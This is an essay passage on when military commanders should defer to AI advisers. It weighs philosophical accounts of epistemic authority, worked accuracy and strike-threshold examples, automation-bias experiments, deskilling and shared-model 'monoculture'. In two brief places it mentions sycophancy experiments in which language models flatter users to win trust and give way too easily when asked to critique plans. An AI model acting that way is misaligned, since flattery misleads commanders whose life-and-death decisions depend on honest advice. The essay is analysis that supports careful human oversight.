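A commander defers to an adviser when she accepts advice because of its source rather than her own assessment of the reasons. The argument for deferring is that if an adviser is right more often than she is, she will be right more often by following the adviser than by following her own judgment. The adviser needs only a record of being right on questions like the one she faces. It does not have to be a partner, hold beliefs or give assurances, so an AI system could qualify just as a colonel could.

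### Authority that replaces one's own reasons

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, developed an influential version of this argument to explain political authority. His test is roughly that an authority's directives bind people if following them would help those people act on the reasons they already have better than deciding for themselves would. Suppose a harbourmaster directs ships through fog and can see them all on radar. The captains already have good reason to avoid collisions, and they will avoid them more reliably by obeying her than by trusting their own eyes.

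Raz also claims that an authoritative directive replaces a person's own reasons, which philosophers call pre-emption. A captain whom the harbourmaster tells to wait should not weigh her order against his tight schedule and the clear water ahead. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) takes a similar example from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. A driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light without weighing her hurry against the fine. She still knows she is in a hurry, but this no longer counts in her decision.

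Raz's argument for pre-emption, in a passage that Lackey quotes, compares it with a compromise:

1. Suppose I can identify a range of cases in which I am wrong more often than the authority.
2. I first make up my own mind in each case, and then give the authority's answer some extra weight.
3. Where the extra weight brings me round to the authority's answer, my rate of error falls to the authority's.
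4. Where I still go against the authority, my rate of error stays as high as before.
5. I therefore reach the authority's level only by letting its judgement replace mine altogether.

Raz assumes that no other relevant information is available. Much of the later dispute turns on how often that is true.

An AI system that passed Raz's test would still have no command authority. It could at most have authority over what a commander believes. Zagzebski extended Raz's account to belief in 2012. In her view, another person's belief has authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by adopting it than by trying to work out the answer myself. The expert's view then replaces my other reasons. Christoph Jäger calls this a "Hobbesian approach" in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). The label fits what Hobbes wrote about commands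 much better than what he wrote about counsel, which he thought nobody had a duty to follow.

Zagzebski supports her view with experiments in which a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red the rest, and subjects predict the next colour. Rats choose green every time, so they are right 75 per cent of the time. People tend to predict green about 75 per cent of the time. Those who mix their predictions at random in that proportion are right only about 62 per cent of the time, because they sometimes misjudge when red will come.

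### Expert opinion as evidence

Lackey thinks that pre-emption leaves people defenceless against a bad authority. She imagines a churchgoer who regards his pastor as an authority on morals, and whose pastor tells him that women are morally inferior to men. If the pastor's word replaces everything else the man knows about women, he has no reason left to reject it. Zagzebski answers that an outrageous claim can show that someone was not an authority after all, as when a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey replies that a claim seems outrageous only when people compare it with what they already know, which pre-emption was supposed to rule out.

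She also sees a problem when trust breaks down. People who have set aside all other evidence for years, and stopped looking for more, have little to go on once they reject the authority they relied on. An admiral who had followed one system throughout a campaign could be in this position if the contractor admitted to a serious fault in it.

In response to Raz's argument, Lackey points out that a person could follow an authority every time without discarding any reasons, simply by giving the authority's opinion enough weight to win. She also argues that a person would do better to follow the authority except when it is highly doubtful, provided they can judge this accurately. She therefore thinks that experts should always count as advisers, whose opinions the hearer weighs with all the other evidence, as a jury weighs an expert witness's testimony.

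Lackey's reply is convincing about ideal reasoners, but real ones may weigh advice badly. She gives the example of someone who knows that she is poor at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. If she weighs his opinion against her own, the prejudice that made her unreliable may also distort the weighing. Similarly, a commander who is overconfident about her own plans may give a warning too little weight.

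### Whether a machine can be an authority

Zagzebski's account begins with what an authority believes. McMyler notes in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power* that her first cases involve trusting how other people form their beliefs, rather than trusting what they tell us. This makes her account hard to apply to a system that may not believe anything.

According to Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Rico Hauswald, a philosopher who works on expertise, identifies three options. We could deny that language models are authorities, accept that they have beliefs, or redefine authority so that it doesn't require belief. Hauswald chooses the third. On his account, deferring to a system means treating its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough to justify adopting the belief they suggest. The outputs must be reliably connected to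 the truth, but the system doesn't need to have beliefs.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this definition makes the rings of a tree an authority on its age. The objection weakens the definition more than the case for relying on the machine, since a forester is right to believe the rings. Bell also complains that a new definition does not help anyone choose between two AI systems that disagree. He would choose between them as if they were human experts, by comparing their past records, any signs of bias, and whether other systems agree with them. Agreement among systems is weaker evidence if their developers trained them on much the same text.

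Mizrahi argues that language models produce "bullshit", the philosophers' term for speech that is indifferent to the truth, and that they cannot take responsibility for it. His point about responsibility matters to anyone who wants an assurance or someone to blame, but it does not show that the output is false. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that accurate prediction gives AI systems genuine expertise. A commander could accept this and still have good reason to follow the predictions, because the argument for deference depends on their accuracy, not on whether the system is an expert.

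### A thousand yes-or-no questions

Suppose a staff asks an admiral and her AI adviser 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a convoy will sail within a week. Before anyone looks at the evidence, yes and no are equally likely to be correct. The admiral answers 700 correctly and the machine 850. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

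They disagree on 360 of the questions. The machine is right on 255 of these, or about 71 per cent, and the admiral is right on the other 105. The machine's 71 per cent is well below its usual 85 per cent, but the admiral should still go with its answer if she knows nothing else about the question.

Suppose she follows her own view on a random fifth of the questions, perhaps to show her staff that she is still in charge. She disagrees with the machine on 72 of those 200 questions, replacing 51 right answers with wrong ones and correcting 21 mistakes, so her total of right answers falls from 850 to 820. Like the people who mixed red and green, she does worse because she departs from the better source without knowing when it will fail.

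The result changes if she can recognise the questions she is good at. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 questions depend on the habits of an enemy admiral whom she has studied for years, and that she is right on 95 per cent of these and the machine on 60 per cent. Since their overall scores have not changed, the machine must be right on about 91 per cent of the other 800 questions and she on about 64 per cent. If she overrides the machine only on questions about the admiral, she gets 190 of those right and the machine gets 730 of the others, for a total of 920.

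| What the admiral does | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always follows her own view | 700 |
| Always follows the machine | 850 |
| Overrides the machine on a random fifth | 820 |
| Overrides it only on the fifth she knows best | 920 |

The admiral has the same overall accuracy in every row, and she follows her own view equally often in the last two. The hundred extra right answers come entirely from her knowing when to use her judgement. A commander who is worse than a machine at most things can therefore still improve its results a great deal, and one with a better general record can do harm by overriding it at the wrong moments. An armed force would have to score overrides separately to know whether its commanders improved on the machine.

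The commander can sometimes misjudge which questions concern the enemy admiral and still do as well as if she always followed the machine. If she overrides it 200 times, and her misplaced overrides are spread evenly across the ordinary questions, she breaks even when 88 of the 200 concern the enemy admiral. If fewer than 88 do, she would do better to follow the machine every time.

Unlike the totals in the table, the figure of 71 per cent assumes that the admiral's and the machine's errors are independent. If both rely on the same faulty reports, they will tend to make the same mistakes. They will then disagree less often, the machine will be right in a larger share of the disagreements, and their agreement will be weaker evidence that they are right.

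### Recognising the exceptions

Raz's argument holds for the random fifth, where the admiral knows nothing that distinguishes one question from another. It fails for the questions about the enemy admiral, because the subject of the question is relevant information. To apply this, a commander needs to recognise such questions before she knows the answers.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, offers a rule for this. Users should defer to a system that has shown itself to be a reliable authority, unless one of four things is true. Applied to the blockade, they might look like this:

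- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system. Its developers tested it on merchant shipping, and the admiral wants to know whether a naval crew will mutiny.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors. The system has predicted too early a sailing date for each of the last six convoys.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
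- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. The minister has just told the admiral by telephone that the enemy has asked for talks.

Lange presents this as a version of Lackey's view, in which the machine's output adds to the user's reasons rather than replacing them, but in practice it comes close to pre-emption with exceptions. Hexsel, who defends a limited form of pre-emption against Lackey, reaches a similar position by allowing people to disagree with an authority in a narrow range of cases. The two could give a headquarters nearly the same instructions, though they would still disagree about how wide the exceptions should be.

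The exception for new evidence is the easiest to abuse, since a commander can nearly always think of something the system does not know. Lange suggests giving the system the missing fact and asking for an updated forecast. If the admiral enters the minister's news and the forecast hardly changes, she has to decide whether the system has misjudged the news or she has given it too much weight. If she records which exception she is relying on before she learns the outcome, her staff can at least check later whether her exceptions were justified.

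She would also need to know the system well enough to use the list. RUSI's *Trust in AI* expects future commanders to understand their "artificial teammates" well enough to challenge them as well as work with them. Lange warns that this is difficult because machines don't show some of the signs people use to detect a failing expert, such as hesitation and self-doubt. Language models can express doubt in words, but this helps only if they express more doubt when they are more likely to be wrong.

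Lange thinks that few current AI systems meet his standard for an authority, which requires sustained accuracy in a defined field, continuing checks on reliability, and a way for users to notice when an exception applies. Some systems that read medical images come close. A military system that forecasts fuel use or port repairs could build up a comparable record. No system or officer has such a record of predicting whether an enemy government will give in, so the argument from accuracy is much weaker at the strategic level, whether the adviser is a person or a machine.

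### Forecasts and what is at stake

Even an accurate forecast does not settle what to do. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) borrow a distinction from economics between prediction, which means using available information to fill in what is missing, and judgement, which means deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be. They argue that as AI makes prediction easier, people will need more judgement, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

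Suppose the AI adviser forecasts an 85 per cent chance that the enemy fleet is about to leave port and attack the blockading ships. The government could order a strike on the fleet while it is still in harbour. A wrongful strike would hit a fleet that was not going to attack, and might turn the blockade into a general war. A wrongful failure to strike would leave the blockading ships exposed to a real attack.

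Let a wrongful failure to strike count as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful strike as *k* units. If the probability of an attack is *p*, the expected harm from striking is (1 − *p*) × *k*, and the expected harm from holding back is *p*. Striking has a lower expected harm only if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1).

If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a wrongful failure to strike, the government should strike only when it is more than 90 per cent confident that striking is right. If a wrongful strike is four times as bad, the threshold is 80 per cent. At 85 per cent confidence, with a wrongful failure to strike counted as one unit of harm, holding back carries an expected harm of 0.85, while striking carries 1.35 on the first valuation and 0.60 on the second. Two ministers who accept the same forecast could therefore reach opposite decisions without either reasoning badly.

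A recommendation to strike at 85 per cent confidence implies that a wrongful strike is less than about 5.7 times as bad as a wrongful failure to strike, even if nobody has written that number down. A commander who defers to a machine's recommendation therefore accepts a judgement about how bad each error would be, along with the forecast. She can separate the two by asking the machine only for the probability and leaving the threshold to the people entitled to set it. A government may still have no legal right to strike first, however high the probability.

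The admiral's own opinion can matter here even if the machine is the better forecaster. Suppose one of the thousand questions is whether an attack is coming, and the machine answers yes. If she has independently concluded that an attack is coming, the probability rises to about 93 per cent, above both thresholds. If she has independently concluded that none is coming, it falls to about 71 per cent, below both. A commander who let the machine's answer replace her own view would put the probability at 85 per cent in either case. In this example, weighing her view with the machine's never changes which answer is more likely to be right, but it can change whether to strike. For a commander, this is a better reason to side with Lackey than the case of the outrageous pastor, since few systems will recommend anything so obviously wrong.

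These figures depend on yes and no being equally likely at the start, which is rarely true of attacks. Suppose the enemy attacks in only one week out of a hundred, and the machine is right 85 per cent of the time in both kinds of week. Over 10,000 weeks it would warn of 85 of the 100 attacks and raise 1,485 false alarms, so only about 5 per cent of its warnings would be correct. A commander who reads "85 per cent accurate" as "85 per cent likely" could start a war over a false alarm.

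Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data there is and how difficult the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined judgement | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a system picks the wrong target |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines should work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

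Placing strategy and command in the last box seems right for judgement but less certain for prediction, since sparse data make human forecasts worse too. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) give a firmer reason for caution in *Prediction and Judgment*, where they argue that good data and clear judgement may both be missing in war. For example, a coalition whose members disagree about what they are fighting for has no agreed value of *k*.

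James Johnson, writing for CSIS, argues that bureaucratic inertia, politicised intelligence and the pressure to act first will blur the line between prediction and judgement. In the blockade case, for instance, somebody has to decide whether a fleet that sails out and turns back counts as an attack, and that choice affects the forecast before any minister considers the stakes. Language models blur the line further because they readily produce recommendations, and Chupilkin found that adding a single sentence can change the priorities those recommendations reflect.

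Setting the threshold before seeing the forecast would make it harder for people to adjust the stakes to suit a decision they already favoured. But Goldfarb and Lindsay also point out that once an organisation can specify its judgement in advance, it can automate the action. A fixed threshold of 80 per cent suits a decision made every day in similar conditions. In a crisis, a minister may learn that morning that the harbour is full of refugees, which makes the value of *k* she set last month out of date.

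### Deference on moral questions

The choice between four and nine is partly a moral one, and a commander might be tempted to defer on that as well. Suppose the enemy starts hiding missile parts in the medicine that the blockade exempts. Patients in the enemy's hospitals will die if the admiral ends the exemption, but the missiles may kill her sailors if she keeps it. The AI adviser recommends ending the exemption. Moral deference would mean accepting that ending it is right because the system recommends it.

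The philosopher Alison Hills argues against moral deference because it can give people a right answer without an understanding of why it is right. An admiral who had simply accepted the recommendation could not explain it to a doctor in the enemy's port. She also would not know what to do if the facts changed slightly, for example if only one shipment in fifty contained missile parts. Nobody would criticise her for trusting the tide tables, because she needs only the times of the tides from them.

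David Enoch defends moral deference as a way to reduce the risk of wronging other people. If someone else is more likely to be right about the exemption, an admiral who insists on her own judgement exposes patients and sailors to the risk of her mistake. Paulina Sliwa, another philosopher whom Lackey quotes, adds that people who suspect they are biased cannot rely on further reflection to correct it, because the reflection may be biased too. An admiral who lost a ship to the enemy's missiles last month might have good reason to trust someone else's view of the exemption over her own.

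With lives at stake, Enoch's argument seems stronger, provided the adviser is more reliable. Even if Hills is right that the admiral loses something by not understanding, the patients and sailors would lose more from a wrong decision. But it is very hard to establish that any adviser is morally more reliable. Sarah McGrath, whose argument Lackey also discusses, points out that we usually identify experts by an independent check that is not in dispute, and that morality has no such check. The admiral can test a prediction that a convoy will sail by waiting, but waiting to learn how many patients died won't tell her whether ending the exemption was right.

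Lackey thinks that we can still choose moral advisers in such cases by looking for other qualities, such as clear explanations, careful listening and openness to people's concerns. Looking for these qualities works less well with language models, which can win people's trust by flattering them, as the sycophancy experiments showed. A model could show all these qualities and still have poor moral judgement.

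Opaque reasoning is a bigger problem for deference on moral questions than for deference on facts. If a system has correctly forecast 85 convoys out of 100, its record can make up for reasoning that nobody can follow. The system has no such record on moral questions, so the admiral has to judge its advice mostly by its reasons. If she can't follow them, she cannot gain the understanding that Hills values, and she has little evidence of the reliability that Enoch's argument requires.

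The system may still produce an argument that she can examine. Suppose its output includes a proposal for her ships to search medicine shipments at sea, which would stop the missile parts and let the medicine through. If she checks that she has enough boarding teams and accepts the proposal because of this argument, she is no longer deferring. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that displayed reasoning can lead users to see a system as a superior mind and defer to it. The admiral could guard against this by asking whether the argument would have persuaded her if a lieutenant had written it.

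## Does machine advice strengthen or weaken a commander's own judgement?

A commander who decides case by case whether to follow a machine needs good judgement of her own, and working with the machine every day may change that judgement. The machine might help her see more, or she might lose the habit of thinking without it. Writing in 2026 about the decision to go to war, Karina Vold looked for ways AI could help the senior commanders who advise on such decisions. The military ethicist Neil Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, instead expects AI to damage the qualities that those decisions need.

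### Vold on supporting intuition

Psychologists have documented more than 200 biases in how people decide, such as looking for evidence that confirms what they already think. Vold regards these biases as partly useful, because many are shortcuts that lead quickly to a good enough decision. But they leave a gap between what a commander decides and what she would decide with perfect information and unlimited time, and Vold thinks AI could fill part of it.

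Vold cites a study based on interviews with 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers, which concluded that they make key planning decisions by professional judgement, discretion and intuition. By intuition she means an expert's ability to take in a complex situation at once, much like Clausewitz's coup d'oeil. It works only in the expert's own field, and developing it takes long practice in settings where failure is safe. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on biases, recommended checking intuitive judgements against structured procedures or even algorithms. Vold would rather use AI to sharpen intuition than to overrule it, and proposes three ways to do so.

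An AI adviser could help a commander narrow the courses of action. A US Army handbook from 2023 allows a commander who is very short of time to have her staff develop only one course of action, which she often chooses by intuition. Vold imagines a system that compares many options against the terrain, the weather, the state of both sides' forces and the civilians in the area, and ranks those that fit the mission. The commander would treat the ranking as one more piece of evidence.

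An AI adviser could also improve the commander's mental models, the simplified pictures of the world that people carry in their heads. Someone uses a mental model when she finds a new address in her own neighbourhood without a map. The adviser might draw diagrams that show important relations, such as which port supplies which enemy base, and help the commander think through imagined scenarios.

The third is to monitor fatigue and stress. Commanders who have gone too long without sleep tend to leave important guidance out of their instructions, according to the Army handbook. Vold also cites the American president's advisers, who met on 12 September 2001 with eyes puffy from lack of sleep. A watch or ring could track a commander's sleep and heart rate, and software could look for signs of strain in what she writes. Either could warn her when she is in a poor state to make decisions.

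Vold argues only that AI could have some benefits for commanders, and does not recommend that armed forces adopt it. She leaves readers to weigh those benefits against automation bias, loss of skill and blurred responsibility, and accepts that someone could agree with all her arguments and still want to keep AI out of command. Her case covers only systems that support human decision-makers rather than replace them. She also warns that current models produce plausible continuations of past patterns rather than foreseeing the future, and that monitoring a commander's body would require consent.

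The proposal on fatigue is the strongest of the three, because the machine would inform the commander about her own state and leave the thinking about the war to her. Narrowing the options is the weakest. If intuition grows through practice, as Vold says, an admiral who has always received a ranked list has had little practice at spotting which options are not worth developing. The list might help her now but weaken her judgement over several years. It would also give whoever designed the ranking some power over her choice.

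Most of the information Vold lists, such as slopes, weather and reserves, is about how to fight. A commander who advises on going to war needs this information, since ministers will ask what a blockade would require, but she cannot learn from it whether the enemy would give in.

### Renic on the limits of foresight

Renic starts from the just war tradition, a body of thought about when war is justified and how people should fight it. One of its principles is that nobody should start a war without a reasonable prospect of success, because a hopeless war ruins innocent lives for nothing. Another discourages limited uses of force, such as missile strikes or raids, that are likely to escalate into open war. Both principles require forecasts, so AI would seem most useful in applying them.

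Renic accepts that people have a dismal record here. Governments have overestimated their chances of victory for as long as they have fought wars, and revenge, fear and frustration have driven many of them to fight. Experts also make the opposite mistake. In February 2022, Russian and Western analysts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. Software holds no grudges and can search more data than any staff could read, so Renic grants that it might help. His argument that it will probably do more harm runs roughly as follows:

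1. Success means something different in each war, and its meaning can change during a war. For Ukraine it might mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state.
2. Past wars are therefore a poor guide to the chances of success in the next one. Some of what decides wars, such as morale, will and luck, also resists measurement.
3. Leaders who rely on AI will tend to concentrate on what it can measure, and to have too much confidence in the result.
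4. They will come to treat success as a technical matter, and will stop asking what they want from the war and what kind of peace should follow it.
5. They will thereby lose what Renic calls a tragic sensibility, which is the recognition that foresight has limits, that uncertainty is permanent and that unchecked ambition is dangerous.

The first three steps are about wrong answers. In the last two, Renic makes the more serious charge that AI will lead people away from the right questions.

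Renic uses the Vietnam War to illustrate both problems. American leaders relied on irrelevant and often inaccurate statistics, and measured progress by the number of enemy dead. They dismissed Vietnamese history and culture, and underestimated how long their opponents would keep fighting. Renic does not think any technology could have turned defeat into victory. He thinks the United States needed a less grandiose aim for the region and more concern for the rights and dignity of the Vietnamese.

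Libya is a better example of his main point, because the forecast would have been right. When NATO countries intervened against Muammar Gaddafi's government in 2011, the military outcome was never in doubt, and Renic thinks an AI system would have confirmed this. But after the victory the country disintegrated politically, and slave markets later appeared on its coast. A correct forecast of victory would not have made the governments ask what would happen afterwards.

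No AI system advised on either war, so these cases show that leaders can neglect a war's aims without a machine's help. They count against AI only if it makes that neglect worse, which Renic gives reasons to expect but does not measure. A language model could even have helped over Libya. An official could have asked it for the five worst things that might follow a victory and had a list within a minute, though someone would have had to think of asking. The mission-analysis tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues support Renic's argument better than his own examples do, because the models tested did worst at identifying what a commander would need to know before deciding.

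Renic also warns of action bias, the tendency to prefer doing something to doing nothing. Goalkeepers facing a penalty, for example, usually dive to one side rather than stay still. A screen full of options may similarly push a minister to act, especially if waiting is not among them. In Payne's simulated crises no model chose a concession, so staff may have to add waiting and conceding to the list themselves.

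Vold and Renic could both be right. An AI system might give an admiral a more accurate picture of her blockade and also make her surer of that picture than she should be. Which effect is larger depends partly on how people respond to machine advice, which researchers have begun to measure.

### How often people follow bad advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by looking at its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they completed ten timed rounds, each in three steps:

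1. They had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.
2. They received a suggestion from an adviser, which the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Some suggestions were wrong. In some rounds no suggestion came.
3. If they had received a suggestion, they could keep or change their answer.

How often people changed their answers after AI advice varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little learning making people overconfident. People who had done well in the practice rounds also changed their answers less often.

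These percentages include changes that followed good advice, so they measure overall reliance on the AI, not just mistaken reliance. The top of the scale also represents very few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice much less often than the public did. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer in about 8 per cent of rounds with bad AI advice, compared with about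 18 per cent for the public.

The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality than the young people in the public sample did. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was thoroughly tested as when it was still in testing, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was human. The young people changed their answers about as often in either case. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, but do not claim to have proved it. The difference could also reflect how the academy selects its students, or the three years of rapid change in AI between the two surveys.

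Kahn and colleagues also report that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This suggests that people ignore good advice far more often than they follow bad advice, but the number of rounds analysed makes the figure doubtful. Four of the nine versions of a round involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each would have received advice about 524 times. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include nearly all of these, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept her answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The comparison of how often people followed wrong advice does not have this problem.

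People can trust machines too much or too little. During the Iraq war in 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues give the opposite example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

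None of this shows how often a general would follow bad advice about a war. A cadet could catch the AI's mistake by comparing the wing with a guide, but a general can't look up whether an enemy cabinet will give in. The advice in these experiments was also a single word, whereas a language model gives an argument for its recommendation. War on the Rocks warns that as models improve, their reasoning may become persuasive enough to hide a weak assumption. The wargame Wilcox and Metcalf described is closer to a general's situation. The team took half an hour to find the flaw in a plausible plan, but the wargame involved only one team and had no comparison group.

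Superiors can also cause officers to rely too much on a machine. Renic cites a report that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system called Lavender had marked in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If a headquarters orders its staff to accept a machine's output, training officers to be sceptical will not help much.

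### What senior officers say they trust

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers much closer to high command, at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Most were between 36 and 55, and the American forces will choose their generals and admirals from among them. In a conjoint experiment, each officer rated nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled military technology in a large war. The features of the technology varied at random between descriptions, so that Lushenko could estimate how much each feature mattered. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports the officers' trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

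| Change in the description | Change in average trust |
|---|---|
| From the fewest civilian deaths to the most | −0.31 |
| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| From shared human control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| From a medium to a high contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

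Whether the technology operated on land, in the air or in space made no clear difference, nor did its adoption by China or Russia. The officers evidently do not trust AI simply because it is new or because a rival has it. One wrote that he would "never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", although he recognised that it would be a big part of the future. Lushenko therefore rejects the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically.

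That conclusion goes further than an experiment on stated trust can support. An officer may sincerely say that a human should always decide, and still approve every recommendation she receives late at night. The descriptions also told officers how many civilians had died and how precise the system was, which a commander does not know when deciding whether to accept advice.

Lushenko presents his results as evidence about strategic decisions, but his survey's scenario was about a technology the Army uses in a war that has already begun. He thinks officers weigh similar factors at every level of war, and he invites anyone who disagrees to repeat the survey with scenarios about deterring or ending a war. He also notes that the survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

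The people in the aircraft experiments had to act on advice, but they were far from high command. Lushenko's survey covered officers much closer to it, who only had to give an opinion. None of the experiments discussed here gave generals both good and bad advice about a war and recorded what they did with it.

### Losing the skill

Relying on machine advice may do more lasting harm than a single mistake, because officers who stop practising their own judgement may no longer be able to recognise bad advice. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, fear that AI will have this effect on command. They argue that officers develop coup d'oeil by repeatedly making their own judgements in uncertain conditions, and that they lose this practice if they accept a machine's judgement each time. Vold's account of how intuition develops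 supports the same conclusion, although she is more hopeful about AI.

The argument is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short for anyone to lose a skill. To find out, an armed force would need to test how well officers plan unaided, let half of them work with an AI adviser for a year or two, and then test them all again without it.

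Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also cite research in which people accepted demonstrably wrong automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time. That is several times the rate in either group in the West Point comparison, so it would be unwise to apply it to officers in general. How often people accept bad advice probably depends heavily on the task and on whether they can check the advice themselves.

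The evidence is better for one part of the worry, that people check less when a machine is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of experiments in which people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. More accurate models might therefore make officers less likely to catch the errors that remain, although the total number of bad decisions could still fall because the models would give bad advice less often.

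Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite a 2024 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, as showing that people with AI can do better than people without it. Lushenko cites research that such pairs do worse than the best human or the best AI working alone. These findings are compatible, since a pair can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the machine alone. To do better than both, the person has to know when to override the machine, a skill that may fade without practice.

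### Why three copies are not three opinions

Besides weakening each officer's judgement, AI could make officers' judgements more alike. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call this "algorithmic monoculture". They argue that a force that relies on the same kind of system everywhere will lack the variety of thinking it needs to notice novelty, deception and surprise.

A commander normally gains confidence when several advisers agree. Suppose an admiral asks her intelligence, logistics and plans sections whether the enemy fleet is about to attack. Beforehand, an attack is as likely as not, and each section is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and all three are wrong 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). They therefore agree 52 per cent of the time, and when they do, they are right in about 98 per cent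 of cases (51.2 ÷ 52).

Now suppose that all three sections ask the same AI model and pass on its answer. The model is also right 80 per cent of the time, and it gives each section the same reply. The sections will then always agree but still be right only 80 per cent of the time, so their agreement gives the admiral no more reason to trust the answer than a single report would.

Real staffs will usually fall in between. The middle row below assumes the sections copy the model's answers on a random half of the questions and work independently on the rest.

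| How the three sections work | All three agree | Right when all three agree | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 52% | 98% | 90% |
| Copying one model half the time | 76% | 86% | 85% |
| Copying one model every time | 100% | 80% | 80% |

As the sections copy the model more, they agree more often, but their agreement becomes weaker evidence. To the admiral, her staff would seem to have become more certain. The copying could also change her decision. Suppose she will order a strike on the fleet only if she is more than 90 per cent confident. Agreement among three independent sections would meet that standard, but agreement among sections that copied the model even half the time would not.

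Copies of a model do not always give the same answer, because the software usually selects its words partly at random. A commander can therefore ask the same question again and place little confidence in an answer that keeps changing, as many did in the tests by Jensen and colleagues. A stable answer may still be wrong, because every copy can share the same error.

Human advisers share errors too. In 2022, experts working in different countries mostly reached the same wrong conclusion, that Kyiv would fall. A staff without AI would not reach the top row of the table either, because its officers attended the same colleges and read the same reports. A shared model could take away much of the independence they have left.

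War on the Rocks points out that an adversary can mislead a headquarters without touching its software, by feeding it decoy formations and false signals. If every section of the headquarters relies on the same model, a decoy that fools the model will mislead them all.

### Writing down the commander's view first

The simplest remedy is for the commander to record her own judgement before she sees the machine's. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want armed forces to keep records of how commanders reasoned, so others can examine them. If each section also writes its estimate before consulting the model, the staff keeps some of the independence shown in the top row of the table, and everyone gets regular practice at judging unaided.

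Both aircraft experiments used this remedy, because every participant had to choose an answer before the advice appeared. Participants still sometimes followed bad advice. No group saw the advice before choosing, so the experiments cannot show how much the remedy helped.

People who have committed themselves to an answer can be reluctant to change it, and a general who has signed her name to a forecast may be more reluctant than a student in a survey. She could reduce this risk by writing down a probability rather than a yes or no, along with the evidence that would change her mind. "I think there is a 60 per cent chance that they will attack, and less if the tankers return to their usual berths" is easier to revise than "They will attack."

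Most strategic decisions take days or weeks, so there is usually time to spend a few minutes writing a paragraph. In an emergency there may be no time for any of this.

### Using AI to argue the other side

After an official inquiry criticised the thinking behind Britain's part in the Iraq war, the Ministry of Defence wrote a handbook that encourages planners to have an independent group challenge their assumptions. AI could do some of this work. An American intelligence research agency is developing a program that reads analysts' reports, suggests evidence they have overlooked and points out weaknesses in their reasoning.

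This remedy suits Renic's worry about questions, because a staff can tell a model to argue that a victory would be worthless, or that the best course is to do nothing. But a model that produced the original plan is a poor critic of it, since it may overlook the same things again. It may also give way too easily, as the sycophancy experiments showed.

The form of the criticism matters too. Kahn and colleagues report that the best ways to reduce automation bias make users question the output and verify it themselves. Explanations that are too simple or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A ten-page rebuttal might therefore just replace one persuasive text with another. The staff would do better to ask for three specific claims that an officer could check that afternoon, such as "The plan assumes that the tanker crews will obey the navy."

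### Hearing unlike models separately

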